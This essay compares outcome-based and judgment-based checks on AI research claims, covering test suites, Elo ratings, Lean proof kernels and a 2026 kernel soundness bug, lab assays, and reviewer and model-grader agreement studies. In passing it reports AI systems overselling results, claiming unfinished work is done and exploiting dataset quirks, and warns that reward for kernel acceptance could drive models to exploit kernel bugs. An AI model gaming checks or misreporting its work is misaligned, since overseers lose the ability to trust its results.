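# Checking AI research claims by outcomes and by judgment

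## Two ways of checking a research claim

A check on a research claim produces a verdict, such as a score, a pass or a rejection, that people use to decide whether to believe the claim. Artificial intelligence (AI) research uses two broad kinds of check. One is to run something and see what happens, such as whether a program passes its tests, one chess engine beats another, or proof-checking software accepts a proof. The other is to ask a reviewer to judge the work, as a referee judges a paper submitted to a journal. The reviewer is now often another AI system.

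This difference may favor capabilities research over alignment research. Capabilities researchers try to make AI systems able to do more, and they can often measure progress on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. This more often requires interpreting evidence that competent people read differently. If judgment turns out to be the weaker check, AI systems could become more capable faster than anyone can establish that they are safe.

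### The parts of a check

Suppose a team wants to use a benchmark to check the claim "this training method makes the model less deceptive". The team writes 1,000 short documents, each with a multiple-choice question about its contents. One document is an inspection report on a car with faulty brakes. A program first asks the model directly what condition the brakes are in. It then asks again within a story in which the model is selling the car and the question comes from a buyer. The program counts one lie each time the two answers disagree. The team has announced that the method succeeds if it at least halves the number of lies. The count is 240 before training and 90 afterwards.

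Every check, including this one, has five parts. The claim is the sentence about deception, which covers more than selling cars. The criterion is the stated condition for success, here halving the count. The procedure is to ask, ask again and compare the counts. The verdict is the result, here a pass, since 90 is below 120. The inference is the step from "the method passed" back to "the method makes the model less deceptive".

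The inference can be wrong even if every step before it is correct. For example, the training might have taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions consistently but left it just as likely to mislead people in open conversation. In that case, the count would still be 90 and the verdict would still be a pass.

In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one commenter gave a similar example from ordinary science. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemical signals they release, and found one published figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating the experiments would not resolve the conflict, because each result is repeatable. The commenter's explanation was that the instrument readings were fine, but one of the measurements rested on a false assumption that the researchers had never noticed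 making. On this account, the chemical leaves the gap between two cells quickly, the cells take longer to reabsorb it, and somebody had timed how long the gap took to clear and reported that as the reabsorption time.

### Telling the two kinds apart

Now suppose the team skips the benchmark and gives the same claim to three alignment researchers. They read the team's paper and 200 conversations with the model, half from before the training and half from after. Each then answers whether the evidence shows that the method reduces deception. The criterion is that at least two must say yes, and two do. The third thinks the model has only become evasive, and that a model dodging a question about the brakes has not become more honest. This check has the same five parts, but the inference is now from "two of three researchers were persuaded" to "the claim is true", and its strength depends on how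 good such researchers are at recognizing deception in a transcript.

The benchmark check is outcome-grounded, meaning that the result of running the stated procedure determines the verdict, regardless of what the evaluator thinks of the work. The expert review is judgment-grounded, meaning that the verdict is the opinion of an evaluator, who may be a person or a model.

The two checks differ in whether the verdict can change when only the evaluator's opinion of the work changes. If the engineer who runs the benchmark comes to believe that the method is worthless, the program will still count 90 lies. But if one of the two persuaded researchers rereads the same conversations and comes to agree with the third, the claim fails its review.

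Under this test, a check can be judgment-grounded even if it runs automatically and produces a number. Many automatic checks use a model grader, a language model that scores outputs or research against a rubric, and these are judgment-grounded. *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how the company measures something close to the running example. An auditing model places the model under test in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. A separate judge model then evaluates the transcript. Leike called this the best alignment metric available, though "very imperfect", and used it to report large improvements between the Claude models of May 2025 and those of November. Nobody needs to read the transcripts to produce the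 score, but it is still an opinion, applied consistently, because a judge model with a stricter idea of deception would score the same transcripts differently.

The thought experiment concerns the evaluator's opinion of the work, but outcome-grounded checks also contain many hidden judgments. For example, someone had to decide that a changed answer about brakes counts as a lie, and that halving the lies was enough. These judgments differ from a reviewer's opinion because once the team has made them, nobody's view of the training method can change the verdict.

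Neither label indicates how good a check is. A benchmark can test a claim very poorly, and people are excellent judges of many things they could not write down a rule for.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and revenue

Leike drew a similar distinction in a November 2024 post, dividing tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues use these terms for the ends of a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about how well someone has done them.

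Identifying the objects in a picture is, perhaps surprisingly, also a fuzzy task. Hardly anyone can specify what makes a shape a bus, but people recognize buses easily. Bowkis and colleagues therefore worry only about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed as well as hard to spell out. A fuzzy question can still have a true answer. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike framed the problem as answering yes-or-no questions whose true answers are "out there somewhere" but usually out of reach, so researchers have to build proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the truth. Whether a model is deceptive is plausibly such a question.

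Crisp and fuzzy describe tasks, while outcome-grounded and judgment-grounded describe checks, and the kind of task does not determine the kind of check. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but the check is judgment-grounded when a referee reads the proof and finds it convincing. Finding out whether a model deceives people is a fuzzy task, but the car-seller benchmark gives it an outcome-grounded check by replacing the question with a narrower one. The team still faces the experts' difficulty in deciding what counts as deception, but now faces it when interpreting a count of 90.

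Bowkis and colleagues see the same problem in alignment research generally. In capabilities work, they argue, researchers can usually measure the property they care about easily, so they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. The equivalent test for alignment would be whether a deployed model takes a harmful action that its developers did not intend, and researchers cannot safely wait to observe that. Instead, they study proxies and then judge how far the results bear on that question.

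*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an April 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. A commenter on the essay drew a starker contrast by looking past individual experiments to the "outermost feedback loop", the point at which a whole research program affects the world. The commenter argued that capabilities research can be measured objectively and relatively easily at that point, at first by AI revenue and later by the world's production of chips and electricity, whereas "alignment can only be evaluated via potentially faulty human judgement". The commenter added that people can try again after a failed attempt to improve capabilities, but may not be able to after a failed attempt at alignment. The comment concluded that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, and that no amount of effort spent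 on automating alignment research would remove that possibility. Carlsmith broadly agreed in a reply, calling it "very possible".

Revenue counts as an objective outcome, even though it depends on the decisions of millions of customers, each with an opinion of the product. An analyst's low opinion of the product doesn't change the sales figure, because the customers have already paid. Revenue is decent evidence that people find a system useful enough to pay for, but weak evidence that a particular change to the training method made it useful, since prices and advertising also affect sales. It provides almost no evidence about deception, because a model that deceived its users skillfully might sell very well.

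The word "only" makes the other half of the comment too strong if it applies to every claim in alignment research. Carlsmith regards much of the field as ordinary empirical science, in which experiments can show that the researcher was wrong. The comment is much more plausible if it is about the final question of whether a very capable system is safe to release, which seems to be what its author meant.

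### Why the distinction matters now

For most of the field's history, people produced research about as fast as others could read it, but that is changing. According to Leike, by the start of 2026 Claude was writing almost all the code for research at Anthropic and doing most of the reading of transcripts. In a statement reprinted by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter, the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, said that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". When the supply of claims grows this fast, the capacity to check them becomes scarce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper by researchers at MIT and two other universities that Clark has also covered, models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human biology limits how far the cost of verifying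 it can fall.

Checking by judgment is harder to scale than checking by outcomes. Given enough hardware, a computer can run a benchmark on a thousand training methods overnight, but three researchers cannot read a thousand papers carefully. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more mistakes when they are under pressure to get through large amounts of AI-generated work. Models can grade the papers fast enough, but then someone needs grounds for trusting the models' judgment.

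The quality of the work also seems to depend on which kind of check is available. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems oversell what they have done, leave out problems, and claim to have finished when they have not. Its author saw this mostly on larger and harder tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. These are one researcher's impressions from heavy use, but they fit the way developers train the models. In reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Where there is no checkable outcome to reward, developers have often used a reward model, which learns to predict what human raters will like. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and contrasted it with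 a real objective such as winning a game (quoted in Willison 2024).

A check can therefore influence research as well as evaluate it. *Benchmarking real work* argues that tasks that are easy to score automatically are also good training material, so benchmarks overrepresent what models have practiced and their scores overstate the models' abilities. The post offers only anecdotal support for this, which is that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand.

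AI-generated research can score well on an outcome-based check without supporting the broader claim people want to make. Anthropic gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, and scored their methods by the "performance gap recovered". If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels but gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the gap. No one's opinion of the agents' ideas affects that fraction. The company tested two of the ideas on held-out mathematics and coding data, then tried the most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. *Automated alignment researchers* reports no statistically significant improvement there. Anthropic cautioned that this was an early trial of a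 single idea with a simple scoring method. It also observed that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they are given, so a high score may show only that a method works on those models and datasets.

The evaluators in that experiment understood the agents' problem well. Future systems may know more than anyone who reviews their work. If so, will only reviewers' judgment become less reliable, or will outcome checks such as test suites and proof checkers become less reliable too?

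## How tests, matches, proof checkers and lab assays reach a verdict

How much to trust an outcome check depends partly on how it produces a verdict. Test suites, chess matches, proof checkers and laboratory assays work quite differently and fail in different ways.

### Executed tests

An executed test needs a program and a list of cases. Each case pairs an input with the output a correct program would give. A second program, the test runner, runs the first program on each input, compares the result with the expected output, and records a pass or a fail. Usually, the program must pass every case to pass the test.

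Suppose a programmer writes code that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A tester runs it on every year from 1901 to 2099, and all 199 cases pass. The rule is still wrong, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The only century year in the tested range is 2000, which is divisible by 400, so the code doesn't fail until 2100. The pass shows that the code gives the expected output for those 199 years. Any conclusion about other years is an inference, and its strength depends on how the tester chose the cases.

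Even a much larger test suite may cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. In August 2026 the developers of Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, rewrote its routine for converting a written decimal such as 0.1 into the binary form computers store. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the new routine passes over five million tests. But 64 bits can form about 18 quintillion patterns, and there is no limit to the decimals someone could type. Five million passes are still good evidence if they include the difficult cases, where a decimal falls almost exactly halfway between two numbers the computer can store.

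Someone has to think of an unusual case before writing a test for it. Carneiro (2024) argues in *Lean4Lean* that testing mostly helps with frequent mistakes that do little damage. Rare, serious mistakes tend to be in poorly tested code, because the developer never considered that they could happen.

Tests can also be wrong. A tester might write a case in which 0.1 + 0.2 should equal 0.3 exactly. Correct code will fail it, because the computer stores all three numbers as nearby binary fractions, and the sum differs very slightly from the stored version of 0.3. Test runners can have faults too, such as a time limit that good code exceeds on a slow machine. A programmer can usually find these errors by working through the failed case by hand. Wrong passes are harder to catch because people rarely investigate a pass.

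### Win rates

In a match, two systems play many games against each other under fixed rules. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, and a system's score is its share of the available points. A score of 64% over 100 games could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 50 wins, 28 draws and 22 losses.

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, converts scores into ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is

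E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, d is 0 and E is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Solving the formula for d gives the rating gap for a given score, d = 400 × log₁₀(E/(1 − E)). For a score of 64%, E/(1 − E) is 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78. The logarithm of 1.78 is about 0.25, so the gap is about 100 points. A gap of 200 points corresponds to a score of 76%, and a gap of 400 to 91%.

After an event, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the number of points the player scored, E is the number predicted for all the games together, and K is a constant the organizers choose. If K is 20, a player who was predicted to score 6.4 out of 10 and scores 8 gains 20 × (8 − 6.4) = 32 rating points.

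The formula works only if one number per player is enough to predict every pairing. If program A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, the ratings put A 200 points above C and predict that A will score 76% against C. But C might have a trick that works on A but not on B, and score 64% against A. The three programs would then beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The best-fitting ratings would all be equal and predict 50% for every pairing, when in each one the stronger program actually scores 64%.

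A win rate measures strength only against the opponents that played. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave all expected scores unchanged, so a rating of 2,800 is meaningful only relative to the other players in the pool. If a new program scores 64% against its previous version, it rates about 100 points higher, but it may have won by exploiting that version's particular habits and may be no better against an opponent with a different style.

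Matches can also mislead for ordinary reasons. One program may have had faster hardware, or crashed in games that the organizers counted as losses. In a short match, luck alone can produce a 64% score.

Developers also compute Elo-style ratings for chatbots from the votes of people who read two answers and pick the better one. The arithmetic is the same as in chess, but each result is a person's opinion, so these ratings are judgment-grounded.

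### Proof kernels

Mathematicians have traditionally relied on referees to check proofs, but some proofs are now far too long for a referee to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026. The project generated 13 million lines in 11 days. A person reading one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 450 days to read them all.

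A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check, down to the basic rules of logic. Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a proof assistant, and Hales calls Lean the most popular one among mathematicians. A small program inside the proof assistant, called the proof kernel, accepts or rejects each step.

Lean's kernel takes a formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language, and a proof of it. In Lean, a proof of "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even" is a function that takes a proof that 12 is divisible by 4 and returns a proof that 12 is even. When a longer proof uses this function, the kernel checks that the input is the right kind of proof. If the input is a proof that 12 is divisible by 3, the kernel rejects the step, even though 12 is divisible by 3 and is even. The kernel checks every step this way, down to the axioms,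 and either accepts or rejects the whole proof.

Finding a proof may take a huge amount of software, including search programs and language models, but none of it has to be reliable because the kernel checks the finished proof from scratch. If a language model makes a mistake in the proof, the kernel rejects it. Only a fault in the kernel, or in the software and hardware that run it, can get a bad proof accepted. A small kernel lets people trust a proof that nobody has read, because experts can check the kernel line by line and write a second version in another programming language to see whether the two agree.

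Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. About 45% of the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, but nobody had yet tested that code systematically.

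### The false disproof of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure, starting from any whole number, eventually gives 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs written by a different programmer in a different language. The disproof was invalid, and Lean had accepted it because of a bug in its kernel.

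In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explained that the kernel had omitted a check it should have made. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound system can prove, and reported the bug. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept any statement. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day.

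Nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel had omitted, but the disproof passed a week-old copy of nanoda that had an unrelated bug, for which a fix already existed. De Moura concluded that a second kernel is still a useful safeguard, since the false proof needed a different bug in each program, but that people who rely on one must keep both kernels up to date. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

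AI helped find several more bugs that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records a separate kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers fixed it three days before Kumar published the disproof. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then found several further mistakes using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The August 10 release lists twelve kernel changes. The developers described five of them as fixes for soundness problems, which are bugs that could let a false proof through. These five include the fixes for Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug. Most of the other changes were precautions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from August 21, describes further fixes, including one for a bug where nanoda had also accepted the false proof.

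Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that second checkers were worthwhile. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, weakens this argument because nanoda caught all the additional bugs Selsam had found by then. Those bugs came from a deliberate search, though, which is a little different from catching a false proof that somebody believed.

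Paulson's other complaint, that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel, seems stronger. Carneiro made a similar point in 2024. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Lean 4's kernel gained several features to make it faster, and they introduced bugs. Several of the faults from the summer of 2026 were in the features Carneiro had listed.

Lean's developers have since added four more kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of False unless the version of set theory assumed in the consistency proof is itself contradictory.

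The consistency proof covers con-leche's own code. It doesn't cover the compiler that turns that code into machine instructions, or the runtime software that con-leche depends on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to be in both compilers.

Lean's official kernel, which has had bugs, checked con-leche's consistency proof. The apparent circularity probably poses little risk in practice, because an ordinary proof was very unlikely to trigger any of those bugs by accident. The risk may be greater with AI systems. Training that rewards a system whenever the kernel accepts its proof encourages it to submit anything the kernel will accept, and on a hard enough theorem a kernel bug may be easier to find than a proof.

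### Laboratory assays

An assay measures a property of a physical sample. In a binding assay, for example, a lab makes a candidate protein, brings it into contact with a target protein and measures how strongly the two stick together. The reading is a number, and the criterion is usually a threshold it must pass.

An assay reading means little without controls, which are samples where the researchers know the right answer. A protein known to bind the target should give a strong signal. If it doesn't, the assay isn't working, and a negative result for the candidate shows nothing. A protein known not to bind should give no signal. If it does give one, the signal comes from something other than the binding the lab wants to measure. The researchers then repeat the measurement, preferably with fresh samples and in another lab, in case the first result came from a contaminated tube.

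Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a lab test of small proteins that Claude models designed to bind to particular targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and the models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets.

Anthropic treated the data for an original sixteenth target as inconclusive and left it out of the results, because the target's molecules clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately. The result for the one target on which the models failed was harder to interpret. The lab confirmed none of the 90 designs as binders, but one gave a weak signal that came back when the lab repeated the measurement. Replication can show that a signal is real, but someone still has to decide whether it is strong enough to count as binding.

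Even a clear pass supports only a narrow claim. For example, a protein that binds tightly to a target involved in a disease is not yet a drug, and Anthropic describes designing such a protein as "just the first step" towards a drug-like molecule.

### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It looks somewhat like CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses that biologists use to edit genes. In a CRISPR system, a stretch of repeating DNA produces RNA molecules that guide the system to its targets. The new system also has a stretch of repeating DNA, next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

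*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a discovery that began when agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual reverse transcriptases. In 21.5 hours, they collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme.

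Earlier studies of a very large phage had already identified the enzyme, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Claude recognized that the enzyme, a neighboring gene and the repeats might all belong to one system. Human scientists then ran all the laboratory experiments.

Those experiments showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. Published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria showed that up to 8% of the phage's RNA came from these repeats fifteen minutes into an infection. RNA that abundant probably has a function, but its abundance gives little idea of what the function is. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme. They had not yet shown that the enzyme works on these RNAs, or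 even that it is active.

Finding out what the system does will take different experiments. Researchers could mix the purified enzyme with the RNAs and look for newly made DNA, using a disabled version of the enzyme as a control. They could also delete the system from a phage, look for something the phage can no longer do, and then put the system back to see whether the ability returns. A deletion that made no difference would be hard to interpret, because the system might matter only under conditions the lab hadn't tried.

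The enzyme system's function was unknown in early October, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) still described it as unknown after an update on October 28. A delay like this is normal. Anthropic pointed out that scientists first noticed CRISPR, too, as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. Retrons, another kind of bacterial system with a reverse transcriptase, were a mystery for about 30 years before a team at the Weizmann Institute showed that they defend bacteria against phages, according to Freethink's *Bacteria’s self-destruct mechanism may unlock next-level genome editing*. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read Anthropic's preprint and called the connection between the enzymes and the repeats "genuinely intriguing". His expert opinion is a good reason to run more experiments, but no assay has yet established the function.

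### Faulty instruments and badly chosen criteria

People can discover that an instrument is faulty without agreeing on what its results mean. A tester may work out the right output by hand, a second kernel may reject a proof that the first one accepted, or a sample that should give no signal may give one. They can then repair the instrument and run the old work through it again. Rechecking proofs is often quick. For example, con-leche can recheck the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds. The largest projects are harder to recheck, and de Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to them. Faults may also go unnoticed for some time. Discussing Lean's troubles, Paulson wrote that another "monstrous bug" might turn up in a proof assistant tomorrow.

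A badly chosen criterion is harder to detect than a faulty instrument, because the instrument works correctly. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that journal editors want to know both whether a theorem is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but not interesting, and checking the proof with four more kernels would give the editors no new information. The team with the car-seller benchmark has the same problem, which flawless counting software would not solve.

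## How expert reviewers and model graders reach a verdict

A journal editor asks mathematicians who know the field whether a theorem is interesting, because a proof checker can't measure that. The mathematicians' answers are opinions and may conflict, but the editor still has to make one decision. Organized reviewing usually gets from opinions to a decision through written instructions, separate scores, a discussion and some way of combining the results.

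### From opinions to a verdict

The instructions often include a rubric, which describes what each score means. On the 2021 review form for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, a 6 out of 10 meant a paper was marginally above the acceptance threshold, and a 5 meant it was marginally below. Without descriptions like these, a generous reviewer might give a 6 to a paper that a strict reviewer with the same opinion of it would give a 4. Even with them, reviewers have to decide for themselves how much an original idea makes up for a weak experiment.

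Reviewers score the work separately before they discuss it. If they talked first, the most confident person might sway the others, and three matching scores would be little better evidence than one. During the discussion, a reviewer who missed an error in a proof can learn of it from one who found it.

The verdict can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose a paper needs a 6 to pass, and three reviewers give it 8, 5 and 5. The average is 6, so the paper passes, but a majority vote would reject it because two of the three scores are below 6. At NeurIPS, a senior reviewer called an area chair recommends a decision after reading the reviews and the discussion, rather than by averaging scores or counting votes. More senior organizers can adjust that decision.

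A model grader follows a shorter version of the same process. It returns a score, often with reasons, and the developer may run it several times and average the scores.

### Agreement and chance

When no outcome can show which reviewers were right, researchers often measure how much the reviewers agree. NeurIPS has done this twice by sending the same papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference, using about 170 of its 1,678 submissions, and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment from 2021, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

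In 2021 the two committees made the same decision on 77.0% of 882 papers. They would often have agreed by chance, because each accepted only about 22.7% of papers. If they had picked papers at random at that rate, both would have accepted the same 5% or so (0.227 × 0.227) and rejected the same 60% or so (0.773 × 0.773), for a total agreement of 64.9%.

A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far reviewers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

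kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the 2021 committees, kappa is (0.770 − 0.649)/(1 − 0.649), or about 0.34. This puts their agreement about a third of the way from chance (a kappa of 0) to perfect agreement (a kappa of 1). The same calculation for 2014 gives about 0.31, but that comparison included only 166 papers, so the difference between the years means little.

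Each committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about the best work. One recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Some of this disagreement was mild. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the disputed papers, they called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Some authors had put more work into answering the committee that seemed more favorable, which may have pushed the two decisions apart. But in other cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

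### Unanimous reviewers can be wrong

Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. If every reviewer trusts papers with long appendices, their agreement, as measured by kappa, will be high even if appendix length has nothing to do with whether the results are true. Running one model grader ten times has a similar problem, because all ten runs may share a mistake.

On 24 papers in the 2021 experiment, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. If one of these papers had a right answer, one of its committees was unanimously wrong. An author who saw only one set of reviews would have had good reason to think the decision was clear.

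Low agreement between reviewers is more informative than high agreement. If two reviewers contradict each other about whether a proof is correct, at least one of them is wrong. Frequent disagreement therefore limits how accurate they can both be, though it doesn't show that the question has no answer.

### Choosing between research proposals

Alignment researchers often have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models can predict which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They first had to find out whether experienced researchers agree with each other.

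The team began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and inferred questions that might have prompted it, such as how to find out why a defense scores well on benchmarks but fails against new attacks. The team added questions of its own and kept 45. Claude then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, and several rounds of mostly automatic filtering cut these to three per question, or 135 in total.

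Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, reviewed the proposals. Four of them worked on each question. They scored each proposal from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for one worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. They also rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair talked through its disagreements and revised its scores. Because the pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, the team could measure how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair:

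| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing between two proposals gives 50% agreement. Baig and colleagues emphasize the rise from 53% for all preferences before discussion to 68% for strongly held preferences after it. That comparison changes both the set of preferences and whether discussion had taken place. Across all preferences, agreement fell slightly after discussion, to 49%. Among strongly held preferences it rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure rests on fewer than 80 comparisons, so the difference could easily be luck. However, averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, which suggests that the conversations did more than pool their opinions.

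The team built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. The proposals in a pair could answer different questions. There were 166 such pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and the team estimates that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time.

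This is the same raw agreement as between the NeurIPS committees, but chance agreement here is only 50%, so kappa is 0.54 instead of 0.34. The comparison favors the safety researchers, though, because the NeurIPS committees had to decide on every paper, while the benchmark includes only cases where a confident researcher saw a large difference. On the proposals as a whole, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance.

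### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on 41%. A model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so the results hardly separate the models from guessing or from each other. General ability doesn't seem to have helped much. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48%, although those two were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

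The human figure is also uncertain, since other ways of limiting the repeated proposals gave estimates between 70% and 82%. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark largely measures how well models predict those two people. Removing the four most frequent proposals leaves 52 pairs, on which the researchers agree about 70% of the time and Fable 5 scores 62%, narrowing the gap from 17 points to 8.

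The models often judged how well a proposal answered the original question, which caused some of their mistakes. They had the same rubric as the reviewers, and it said to judge the ideas themselves instead. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points. Several models also changed their verdicts when the team swapped the order of the proposals.

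Neither the researchers nor the models had much time, however. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading and scoring the proposals for five questions and another 60 discussing them. With three proposals per question, that is ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Most models wrote at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per comparison, with no discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when the team let it reason for longer, but most other models did not improve consistently. The 77% and the 60% are therefore results from quick judgments, and a researcher with a day to look up earlier work might rank the proposals differently.

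Quick opinions decide what people work on. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals written by an earlier AI system in the first round of selection for the real fellowship. The selectors ranked one last and the other 37th out of 74, and didn't notice that a model had written either. The team took this partly as a sign that models can write decent proposals and partly as a sign of the limits of hurried review.

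### Strict and lenient graders

A model might be bad at the odd task of predicting a particular researcher's taste but good at spotting a flawed experiment. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the second skill with 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan and left out the results. Twelve models then judged whether the plan could properly test the hypothesis.

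The labels came from the conference's reviewers, who had scored each paper for soundness. The team kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores, and dropped those with middling average scores. That left 641 proposals with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

With ordinary instructions, the models approved 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals on average. When they were told to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong, false approvals fell to 19.9%, but the share of good proposals they recognized also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the stricter ones.

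The strict instructions made the models harsher but no better at telling good proposals from bad ones. Under the ordinary instructions, the models correctly judged 26.0% of the bad proposals and 91.8% of the good ones, which averages to 59%. The average under the strict instructions was 58%, and random guessing would average 50%. Results varied by model, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict instructions. A team that uses a model grader therefore has to test its instructions on examples with known labels, because wording that works for one model may not work for another.

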